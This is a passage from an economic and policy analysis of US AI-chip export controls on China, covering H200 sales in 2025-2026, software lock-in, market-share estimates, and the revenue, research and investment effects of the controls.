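The growth of Chinese memory production gives some support to Brookings' prediction that scarcity would increase Chinese investment. Huawei used Samsung's memory until it could no longer get it, and only then urgently needed a Chinese supplier. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its high-bandwidth memory capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Some of that increase is probably a response to the controls, though nobody knows how much. Lennart Heim, who thinks Nvidia exaggerated Huawei's strength, nevertheless told The Wire China that there were good arguments against export controls.

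A response of this kind takes years, so the date of a sale matters. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes about 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. Three million H200s equal 3.4 years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate, but would equal two to three months of output at the 2030 rate.

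## Whether buyers stay dependent on American technology

China will probably be short of AI chips for several more years. Supporters of sales expect Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips today to stay with them once Huawei's are plentiful, and Huawei to grow more slowly in the meantime. The H200 tested both expectations between December 2025 and November 2026, but the test was imperfect because Chinese officials influenced the outcome at least as much as Chinese customers did.

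### How a chip keeps its customers

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming library, and never program the chip directly. PyTorch passes each step of the calculation to a kernel, a small program that does one job on one kind of chip. Nvidia released its software platform, CUDA, in 2007 and has been adding and tuning kernels ever since. A company that moves to Huawei's chips needs equivalent kernels from Huawei's platform, CANN. Where Huawei has a good one, the PyTorch code may run with few changes. If the company wrote its own kernels to gain speed, its engineers have to rewrite them and then work out why the model trains slightly differently on the new chip. They also have to learn how the new machines fail.

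Much of this cost is fixed, because rewriting the software costs about as much for a thousand chips as for a hundred thousand. Suppose switching takes $50 million of engineers' time and chips cost $30,000 each. For a buyer of 1,000 chips, switching adds $50,000 per chip, which is more than the chip costs. For a buyer of 100,000, it adds $500 per chip, or less than 2 percent of the price. Lock-in is therefore strong for a university or a small start-up and much weaker for the few companies that buy most of the chips.

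The largest American developers behave as this arithmetic suggests. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic, which already used three makers' chips, announced in October 2025 that it would take up to a million TPUs, and OpenAI agreed the same month to buy six gigawatts of AMD chips. These companies could still buy from Nvidia, but they wanted lower prices, or more chips than one supplier could deliver. Chinese companies have the same reasons to spread their purchases, and they also have to worry that Washington will cut off their supply.

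Inference is easier to move off American chips than training is. A company that serves one finished model to millions of people only has to get a fixed set of operations running well once. Researchers who train models keep changing the design, which requires new kernels, and in training a fault in one chip can interrupt thousands of others. The Chinese market seems to be dividing along this line. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market while Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models.

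### Processors, cars and phones

Huang's comparison with x86 and ARM processors and Patel's with Tesla's cars and Apple's phones each fit some buyers better than others.

The x86 processor family began with an Intel chip in 1978 and lasted because people owned millions of programs that ran only on x86 and that they could not convert. But Apple, which controls its own operating system, moved its Macs from PowerPC processors to x86 in 2006 and from x86 to ARM in 2020, and kept its customers both times. A large AI developer is in much the same position as Apple, since a handful of programs do most of its computing and it has the source code for all of them. A small company that downloads other people's software is more like an ordinary PC owner. Even x86's position has become less secure with the Chinese government, whose December 2023 guidelines steer its offices away from computers with Intel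 and AMD processors.

Cars have very little lock-in. Tesla began making cars in Shanghai at the end of 2019 and sold many of them, but in 2025 the Chinese company BYD overtook it as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars. Phones have moderate lock-in. People who give up an iPhone lose their apps, though in China much of daily life runs through WeChat, which also works on other phones.

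Tesla and Apple also had their products made in China, which trained suppliers that Chinese rivals could then use. Nvidia doesn't make its AI chips there, so its sales would probably help Huawei less than these cases suggest. But the cases do show that an excellent foreign product can lose its lead in China without any American export ban.

### A year of H200 sales

Nvidia had already struggled to sell the H20 in China. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, a few months after the company regained permission to sell that chip, its data-center chip sales to China were "essentially nil", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Kress, then the finance chief, told investors that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to climateerinvest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings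 Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

Almost no H200s were delivered in the eight months after Trump approved the chip that December, and both governments were responsible. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's study of Chinese commentary on the H200, describes the first delays. Beijing had authorized 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but it was also considering whether to require buyers to include a quota of Chinese chips with every order. By early February, the State Department was pressing for tighter rules and holding up licences for a security review.

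The two sets of rules then contradicted each other, and the orders got stuck at customs. Washington required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that "very few" H200s had shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

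Sales then picked up. Nvidia's published outlook for the quarter to 25 October assumed no revenue from data-center computing in China, but AsiaOne reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there that quarter. If these were all H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000. That fits reasonably well with AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

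Another number in that report is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia recorded. Perhaps Nvidia doesn't count such chips as sold until the customer takes delivery, or perhaps the estimate is too high.

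Nvidia announced its halt 11 days after that report appeared. The new American rule on remote access had come out the day before the announcement. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day it announced the halt. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing still hadn't approved large imports. Any of these could explain the decision.

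Chinese companies clearly wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Huang's claim that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia therefore looks right, but it is less clear that they are locked in, because when chips are this scarce, a company that didn't depend on CUDA would place the same orders.

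Beijing's restrictions also mattered more than the companies' preferences. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a fifteenth of the three million that McGuire had considered for the year.

### Speed or self-reliance

Chinese commentators argued over the H200 almost as much as American ones did. Those who favored buying it said China had plenty of engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power, so its developers trained models slowly and could not offer them widely. *Securities Times*, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that Nvidia's H100 and H200 still had an advantage for training-heavy work.

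Opponents pointed to the H20, a chip that Chinese companies had built systems around before Washington stopped its export without warning in April 2025. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December that a temporary loosening could not restore trust. Wang and Delach also found writers who feared the outcome Sacks and Krishnan hoped for, that Nvidia's chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed users and feedback.

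China also had security concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. State media worried that outsiders could track foreign chips or shut them down. American proposals for chips that report their location make that fear more credible, so requiring this feature may make Beijing less willing to buy, though it would make sales safer for Washington.

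*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in. Lutnick and Huang hold the same theory, but the newspaper concluded from it that China should build its own software.

That reaction shows a gap in the theory. Lock-in works on a company that compares costs one purchase at a time and keeps finding it cheaper to stay than to switch. A government can look further ahead, forbid the purchase, and help pay for everyone to switch. Wang and Delach put Beijing's support for its chipmakers at as much as $70 billion.

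Beijing seems to have settled on a compromise. According to The Information, officials told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. This gives Chinese developers American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steers inference, which Huawei's chips do best, toward Huawei. That is close to the worst possible split for anyone who favors sales as a way to weaken Huawei, because the H200s speed up Chinese models but take few customers from Chinese chipmakers.

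### Zero, 8 percent or 34 percent

Three very different figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market are in circulation, and people on both sides quote whichever suits them.

| Nvidia's share | Source | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Huang | Said in 2025 and again in 2026 | Apparently Nvidia's own current sales of AI chips in China |
| About 8% | Bernstein, a brokerage | Forecast for 2026 | China's AI chip market, on an unstated measure |
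| 34% | IDC, a market research firm | January to June 2026 | Number of data-center AI chips shipped, whatever their power |

Huang's "zero" was close to the truth when he said it, if he meant Nvidia's own sales of chips for Chinese data centers. Nvidia's annual report, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from that market. The $2.4 billion quarter made the figure out of date.

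Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of the market in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to around 8 percent in 2026 while Huawei's rose to about 50 percent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

IDC's figure comes from a report that Reuters obtained in October, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) was among the articles that repeated it. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note from the investment firm AdValorem, puts the total for all makers at 2.008 million, so IDC's 34 percent is Nvidia's share of chips shipped.

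Bernstein and IDC are unlikely to both be right if they measured the same thing. If 678,000 chips were 8 percent of a year's market, that market would be about 8.5 million chips, but it was only two million in six months. Bernstein may have counted money instead of chips, or its forecast may have been too low.

It is also unclear which products made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. Two weeks after the period ended, Kessler called H200 deliveries trivial. IDC didn't specify which products it had counted, or even whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. AdValorem says the total excludes the banned chips. It could include leftover H20s, chips that arrived through intermediaries, or weaker cards that need no licence.

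The computing power Nvidia supplied depends heavily on which chips it sold. Its 678,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 1.6 billion if all were H20s, or 10.7 billion if all were as powerful as the H200. McGuire's mix of the 910C and 950 implies an average TPP of 10,000 for Huawei's 572,000 chips, or 5.7 billion in total. So with the same 34 percent share, Nvidia may have supplied less than a third as much computing power as Huawei, or almost twice as much.

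### Whether Washington or Beijing pushed Nvidia out

Huang says the American controls handed the Chinese market to Huawei. Many of his critics answer that Beijing always meant to replace foreign chips and would have done so anyway. The dates don't fit either account very well.

China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. Its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign components, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Washington began to cut Huawei off from American technology that same year, and Chinese chipmakers then "rushed to become self-sufficient", according to ABC News. But Huang puts Nvidia's share before the controls at about 95 percent, so years of official encouragement had barely reduced it.

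After the controls the share fell quickly, to 66 percent in 2024 by Bernstein's estimate and to about 40 percent in 2025. The controls may not explain the whole fall, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the first controls, and demand for AI chips rose sharply everywhere. Nobody knows how hard Beijing would have pushed for Chinese chips during that boom if American ones had still been freely available.

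From the second half of 2025, the evidence points more clearly to Beijing. Washington was willing to sell the H20 and then the H200, and Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but Chinese officials held back most of the orders. News reports usually cite both American and Chinese policy. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, lists American limits on what Nvidia may sell, Beijing's import approvals and its support for local chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributes the retreat to geopolitics and self-reliance.

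Most likely, the controls gave Huawei its opening and Beijing now protects it. The two causes are linked, since the controls are part of why Chinese officials distrust American supply. If this is right, Huang's argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Chinese companies have since done much of the one-time work of moving to Huawei's software, and lifting the American rules would not undo that, so lock-in now partly favors Huawei.

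Chipmaking equipment is a useful comparison because foreign companies still sell a lot of it to China under partial controls. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, puts their share of the Chinese market at about three quarters. But since mid-2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales there have shrunk by about 3 percent a year, while the top five Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown by 36 percent a year. By continuing to sell, foreign companies seem to have kept most of the market so far, but they haven't stopped local rivals from growing fast.

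American chip sales would probably do even less to hold Huawei back at the moment, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that SMIC could not keep up with its orders. Competition from Nvidia's H200s could still reduce Huawei's profit by lowering its prices. Demand had raised the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20 percent. If competition reversed that rise, Huawei's revenue from each chip would fall by about a sixth (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), even if it kept all its customers.

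### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

In April 2026, Huang told Patel how bad it would be if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. The same month, DeepSeek more or less did so, tuning its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, while DeepSeek gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. Alibaba and Tencent offered the model through their cloud services within hours, and the release brought forward Chinese orders for Huawei's 950PR chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

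This is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer can stop using CUDA for inference. It is weaker evidence about training, because the 950PR is mainly an inference chip and Huawei didn't plan to release its training version, the 950DT, until the last quarter of the year. V4 also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which suits a chip with a fast processor and slow memory.

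Huang's larger fear was that models like DeepSeek's V4 would spread Huawei's hardware abroad. That depends on V4 running badly on other hardware, but DeepSeek published it in standard formats that work with CUDA software. An Indian company that downloads V4 can run it on the Nvidia chips it already has. It may have to tune the model itself to get the best speed, which was Huang's point about what works out of the box, but it would not have to buy from Huawei.

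CANN is growing. Tom's Hardware puts its community at more than four million developers, though it is still much smaller than CUDA's. Chinese developers now have to use CANN because they can't get enough Nvidia chips, so the market-first argument that scarcity has helped Huawei seems right.

### Competition in other countries

Huang hopes that sales to China will also keep other countries on American hardware. The US government has pursued that aim directly since 2025, without waiting to see what Chinese developers choose.

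The Biden administration had been more restrictive. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let about 18 close allies buy American AI chips freely, while capping sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. That month Trump also toured the Gulf and announced large chip deals there, including a planned five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42, an Emirati one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips.

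The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, takes the same approach further. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, data centers, models and applications, and the US government supports them with diplomacy and finance. Goujon and colleagues think the opportunity is real, because for now only the United States can supply AI computing to the world on a large scale. Developers in India alone have announced almost 20 gigawatts of AI data centers since 2025, though they may not build all of them.

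Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. According to Goujon and colleagues, those efforts failed under the threat of an American backlash. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it also warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export law. Washington has since made some trade deals conditional on the other country following American export controls. A government that buys a few thousand chips from Huawei risks losing access to far more of Nvidia's, so turning Huawei down is an easy choice while the company has little to offer.

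Huawei's chips are also harder to sell abroad because they use more electricity. Its CloudMatrix system, built from Ascend 910Cs, needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's comparable system for the same computing power. China has enough spare power to accept this, but many countries in Southeast Asia do not. Huawei might get around the problem by selling solar panels and batteries along with the chips.

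The chip shortage inside China has probably helped American companies by leaving Huawei few chips to export. McGuire's argument that H200 sales would free more Huawei chips for export is therefore plausible, but Beijing limited imports, so the H200 episode did not test it. Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to have little capacity to compete abroad before 2030. Until then, selling H200s to China looks like a poor way to defend the rest of the market against Huawei.

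The bigger threat to an all-American package may come from Chinese models running on American chips. These models are cheap and nearly as good as the best ones, and nobody can take them back once a customer has downloaded them. Goujon and colleagues think the Fable 5 shutdown made them more appealing, and criticize Washington for assuming that other governments will readily give up sovereignty in return for American technology. A Malaysian or Saudi official who read about Lutnick's hope of getting developers "addicted" might draw the same lesson as *People's Daily* did, but still have no other supplier to switch to.

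## What the selling country earns

Chip sales to China bring in money even if the buyers later switch to other suppliers. Supporters expect that money to reward American shareholders, add to government revenue, support jobs and fund research. They also expect the trade to give the US government some influence over Chinese AI. These returns differ greatly in size and go to different people.

### Where $20 billion would go

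Suppose Nvidia sold $20 billion of H200s to China in a year. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) of about 75 percent for the quarter to October 2026. At that margin, the chips would cost $5 billion to make, and much of that would go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The US government's 25 percent share of the revenue would take another $5 billion, leaving Nvidia about $10 billion before tax and its other costs.

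Revenue of $20 billion would bring few jobs. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had $130 billion of revenue and about 36,000 employees, or $3.6 million per employee. At that ratio, $20 billion corresponds to about 5,500 jobs, and the true number is probably lower because selling more of a finished design takes few extra people.

The extra research is also likely to be small. In the October quarter, Nvidia's operating expenses, which include all its research, came to $9.2 billion. It paid shareholders about three times as much, $28.1 billion, through dividends and share repurchases. Nvidia isn't short of money for research, so most of an extra $10 billion would probably go to shareholders too. A chipmaker with smaller profits might well spend more of it on new designs.

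### What China was worth to Nvidia

China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. This roughly matches Nvidia's annual reports, in which China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 26 percent of revenue in the year to January 2022. Sales there rose from about $7 billion that year to $17 billion in the year to January 2025, because Nvidia kept designing chips that the rules allowed. China's share of revenue still fell to 13 percent, because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

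The H20 ban caused a more direct loss. In April 2025 Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. The final charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. It also lost about $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next. For comparison, at its October 2026 rate Nvidia earns $4.5 billion of operating profit in less than a week.

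Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year, from $57 billion to $115.8 billion, with almost no Chinese data-center business. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up only about 2 percent of the total. The company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week, without any Chinese data-center computing revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, so its dealings with suppliers have kept growing without the Chinese demand that Huang considers important to them.

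Nvidia's fast growth elsewhere doesn't prove that it lost little in China, since it might have grown faster still. Huang's figure of $50 billion a year looks plausible for a reopened market, provided Beijing let companies buy. If China again provided 20 to 25 percent of revenue, and sales elsewhere stayed the same, it would add about $28 billion to $38 billion a quarter, or well over $100 billion a year, which is almost certainly too high. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the whole Chinese AI chip market could reach $67 billion a year by 2030, less than Nvidia's data-center business took in during the October quarter alone. That estimate may be too cautious, given that three Chinese companies ordered $35 billion of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards. McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centers as Chinese ones, but thinks the main reason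 is that the Chinese companies can't get enough chips.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 also puts at risk revenue from data centers outside China that serve Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that the server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. But delayed contracts may still go ahead under a licence, and servers meant for Malaysia can be sold to buyers elsewhere, such as in Texas.

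### Forecasts of lost research

The worry about research applies to the whole chip industry, most of which earns far less than Nvidia. Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, describe a "virtuous circle" in which heavy research spending leads to better chips, more customers and higher profits, which then fund more research. American chip companies spent 17 to 20 percent of their revenue on research, compared with 7 to 14 percent for companies elsewhere. They could afford this because about 80 percent of their revenue came from exports. Varas and Varadarajan worked for Boston Consulting Group, and the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned their study.

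A study that modeled 32 kinds of chip found that companies outside the United States already offered alternatives for over 70 percent of Chinese demand. The study estimated that a complete ban on sales to China would therefore cost American companies 37 percent of their revenue and cut their research by 30 to 60 percent. Just keeping the restrictions of early 2020 would lower the American share of the world market from 48 to 40 percent within three to five years.

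That second forecast was wrong. Washington tightened its restrictions considerably, but the American share was 50.4 percent in 2024, according to *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank ITIF. Research spending, which Varas and Varadarajan expected to fall from $40 billion to between $30 billion and $35 billion, had risen to $56 billion, though the two studies measure it slightly differently. The AI boom helped, and Washington licensed many sales to Huawei that the forecast had assumed would be lost.

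ITIF makes a similar forecast for a complete break with China. American companies would lose $77 billion of revenue in the first year, along with over 80,000 jobs in the industry. Its estimate of lost research is a single multiplication:

17.7% of revenue spent on research × $76.7 billion of lost revenue ≈ $13.6 billion

The model assumes that research falls in proportion to revenue, so its results aren't evidence that this happens. Its estimate of job losses rests on a similar assumption, that about $920,000 of revenue supports one employee. Varas and Varadarajan expected a slightly larger loss of revenue to eliminate at most 40,000 jobs.

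ITIF's forecast also covers every chip that American companies sell in China, including those for phones and cars, while ITIF calls the actual controls "limited". ITIF also underestimated the industry's growth. With no break, it expected the entire American chip industry to earn about $396 billion in 2029. Nvidia alone was earning at a rate of $463 billion a year by October 2026, though some of that is for servers and networking equipment.

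One of ITIF's results counts against the claim that controls mainly help Chinese chipmakers. Of the $77 billion, only $9 billion would go to companies in mainland China, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. ITIF got these figures by dividing the lost sales among other countries according to their existing market shares. That method is reasonable for memory chips, which South Korea makes in large numbers, but it makes little sense for AI processors, because the obvious replacement for Nvidia in China is Huawei.

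### What happened to companies under past controls

The most careful study of actual losses is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. They collected the dates on which the Commerce Department put Chinese companies on its restricted lists, and used a database of business relationships to find those companies' American suppliers. They found 156 affected suppliers between 2010 and 2022, mostly makers of electronics and industrial machinery.

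In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 percent worse than standard stock market models predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues then compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similar companies that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. Their capital spending did not fall significantly. The researchers take this to mean that controls force companies into short-term cuts without much changing their long-term prospects. Research spending was not among the main outcomes they measured.

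The study also found a loss of influence, which is harder to measure in dollars. The suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers as well, probably because they feared that those customers would pass goods on or be listed later. The listed Chinese companies kept about as many suppliers as before, but more of those suppliers were now Chinese. Both results support the market-first claim that controls weaken American ties with Chinese industry more than the rules require.

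CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares companies' research spending in the two years before and after the controls. It covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading chip companies, as of September 2024. The author, Andreas Schumacher, used what managers had told investors to decide which companies the controls had affected.

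| Controls | Companies affected | Companies not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | Research up about 30%, patent filings up 21% | Research up about 30%, patent filings up 12% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Research up 68% | Research up 27% |

Schumacher had no patent figures for the later controls, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months. He also found no case in which managers told investors that controls had reduced innovation.

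The study counts strongly against the prediction that controls would force leading chip companies to cut their research, but it doesn't show that export controls increase research. The 2022 controls covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so the companies they affected were the ones that gained most from the AI boom that began weeks later. Nobody can observe how much research the same companies would have done in the same boom without controls. The sample also leaves out any company that did badly enough to drop out of the index before September 2024.

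The two studies are compatible. Most of the controls that Crosignani and colleagues examined came before the AI boom, when a supplier that lost a Chinese customer had no other buyers waiting.

### Losing the whole market

Past controls took away only part of the Chinese market, since Nvidia could still sell weaker chips there. Makers of chipmaking equipment did even better. The China revenue of the three largest American ones, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). This was probably because Chinese factories were stocking up before the next round of controls. If so, a study that ends in 2024 includes sales that would otherwise have come later and misses the drop that follows.

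CSIS suggests further reasons why its result may not apply to other cases. Governments were subsidizing chipmaking heavily. The affected companies also kept their best customers and suppliers, such as the American cloud companies and TSMC, and were profitable enough to absorb a loss. Nvidia might keep all these advantages even under a complete and permanent ban, but a company that makes ordinary chips for Chinese phones has no AI boom to make up for lost sales.

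The greatest long-term harm from not selling may be that Chinese companies earn the revenue instead. If they took all of the $67 billion market that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2030 and spent the same share of revenue on research as American companies do, they would have about $12 billion a year for new designs. American sales could reduce that amount. Nvidia's research doesn't depend on Chinese revenue, so limiting its rivals' research budgets is a better argument for selling than the need to pay for its next chip. But the argument fails if Beijing replaces the lost revenue with subsidies.

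### What the same chip could earn elsewhere

A sale to China adds its full value to American income only if the chip would otherwise have gone unmade or unsold. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost:

net gain = value of the sale to China − value of the best other use of the same factory capacity

McGuire says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. Suppose an American cloud company and a Chinese company would each pay $30,000 for the same H200. Nvidia would get $30,000 from the American sale but only $22,500 from the Chinese one, because the government would take 25 percent. Selling to China would cost Nvidia $7,500 and bring the government the same amount. These would cancel out, but the country would still lose a little, because it would give up the profit the cloud company expected to make from the chip.

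Nvidia would need to charge Chinese buyers $40,000 a chip to earn as much as it would from an American buyer. Chinese buyers might pay that, since servers in mainland China were selling in October 2026 for over $100,000 per H200. The government would then collect $10,000 a chip, and the country's gain would be that amount minus whatever the American buyer lost by going without.

ITIF's model leaves out opportunity cost because it treats every lost Chinese sale as lost for good. That assumption is consistent with Crosignani and colleagues' finding that ordinary suppliers failed to replace their Chinese customers with buyers in the United States or allied countries within three years, but it doesn't fit a market where other buyers are waiting.

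There are exceptions even during a shortage. Nvidia had already made large numbers of H20s when the ban came. Few buyers elsewhere wanted them, and Nvidia later reported selling only about $650 million worth outside China. The opportunity cost of selling those chips to China was close to zero, so nearly all the revenue would have been a financial gain.

Older chips can also come from spare capacity. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, uses TSMC's 3nm process. As production moves to 3nm, the 4nm lines that make H200 processors will have more room, and making an extra one will no longer displace a better chip. The H200's memory may stay scarce for longer, because memory makers can use the same factories for newer products. Making more H200s avoids displacing newer products only if the processor and memory factories both have spare capacity.

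The opportunity cost also falls over time, since suppliers can build new factories in response to Chinese orders. If a quarter of the chips for a $20 billion order came from capacity that would not otherwise exist, the order would add $5 billion of sales and divert $15 billion from other customers. The share from new capacity is probably small within a year or two, but over five years it could be most of the order.

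### Investing in Chinese AI companies

The market-first argument applies to investment as well as chips. On this view, Chinese AI companies will find money anyway, so Americans might as well own part of them and share in the profits. DeepSeek, for example, grew with money from its founder's hedge fund, without American venture capital. Beijing also has plenty to invest. According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024, the third of its kind.

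This argument is stronger for allowing investment than for selling chips, because Chinese money can do the same job as American money, while an Ascend 910C is a worse chip than an H200. If Chinese investors would replace every American dollar, a ban on American investment would leave Chinese companies with the same funds and cost Americans their returns.

The usual reply is that investors bring more than cash. A well-known venture capital firm helps a young company hire managers and find foreign customers, and its name attracts other investors. A state fund can replace the money more easily than the contacts. President Biden's executive order of August 2023, which started the current restrictions on American investment in China, relied on this reasoning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese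 AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of all investments in those companies. The count does not measure how much the investors' advice helped.

A ban on investing in Chinese developers also costs American funds less than the profit they would have made in China, because they can invest the money at home. Suppose a fund could turn $100 million into $500 million by backing a Chinese developer, or into $350 million by backing an American one. The ban costs the fund $150 million rather than the full $400 million profit, and an American company gets the fund's money and advice. Returns from China are also uncertain, since Beijing can stop a company from listing its shares, as it did with the payments company Ant Group in 2020.

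The Treasury Department's rules under Biden's order took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban some investments in chips, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they must report an investment if the figure is above 10²³. Separate bans cover military, intelligence and mass-surveillance systems, and the limit is lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

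DeepSeek's V3 model shows where these limits fall. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the limit for a ban. If V3 had been DeepSeek's largest model and none of the other bans applied, an American fund could have invested in the company, provided it reported the investment to the Treasury. The limit will apply to more companies as developers train larger models.

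In December 2025 Congress put the restrictions into law as part of the annual defense bill, so a future president can't simply withdraw them. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered, and extends the restrictions from China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new rules.

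Both the existing rules and the law make an exception for publicly traded shares, as long as the buyer gets no special rights over the company. An American pension fund can buy shares in a listed Chinese AI developer, but a venture capital firm may not buy a stake with a board seat in the same developer if the developer's models are over the limit. The exception is consistent with the market-first argument where investors supply only money, while the ban applies where they could also supply expertise.

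## Whether a lead in computing power reduces the danger

Giving up chip sales to China costs American companies money, and the main reason to accept that cost is that it might make the world safer. This works only if the chip shortage leaves China with weaker or later models and somebody uses the extra time to reduce the danger. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test so far of whether that happens.

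### How chips turn into ability

Developers improve models partly by making them larger and training them on more data. Doubling both takes four times the computing power. The final training run uses only part of a developer's computing power, because developers first try out many ideas on smaller models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that most of it paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models. Once a model is finished, every running copy needs chips too, which leaves fewer for research.

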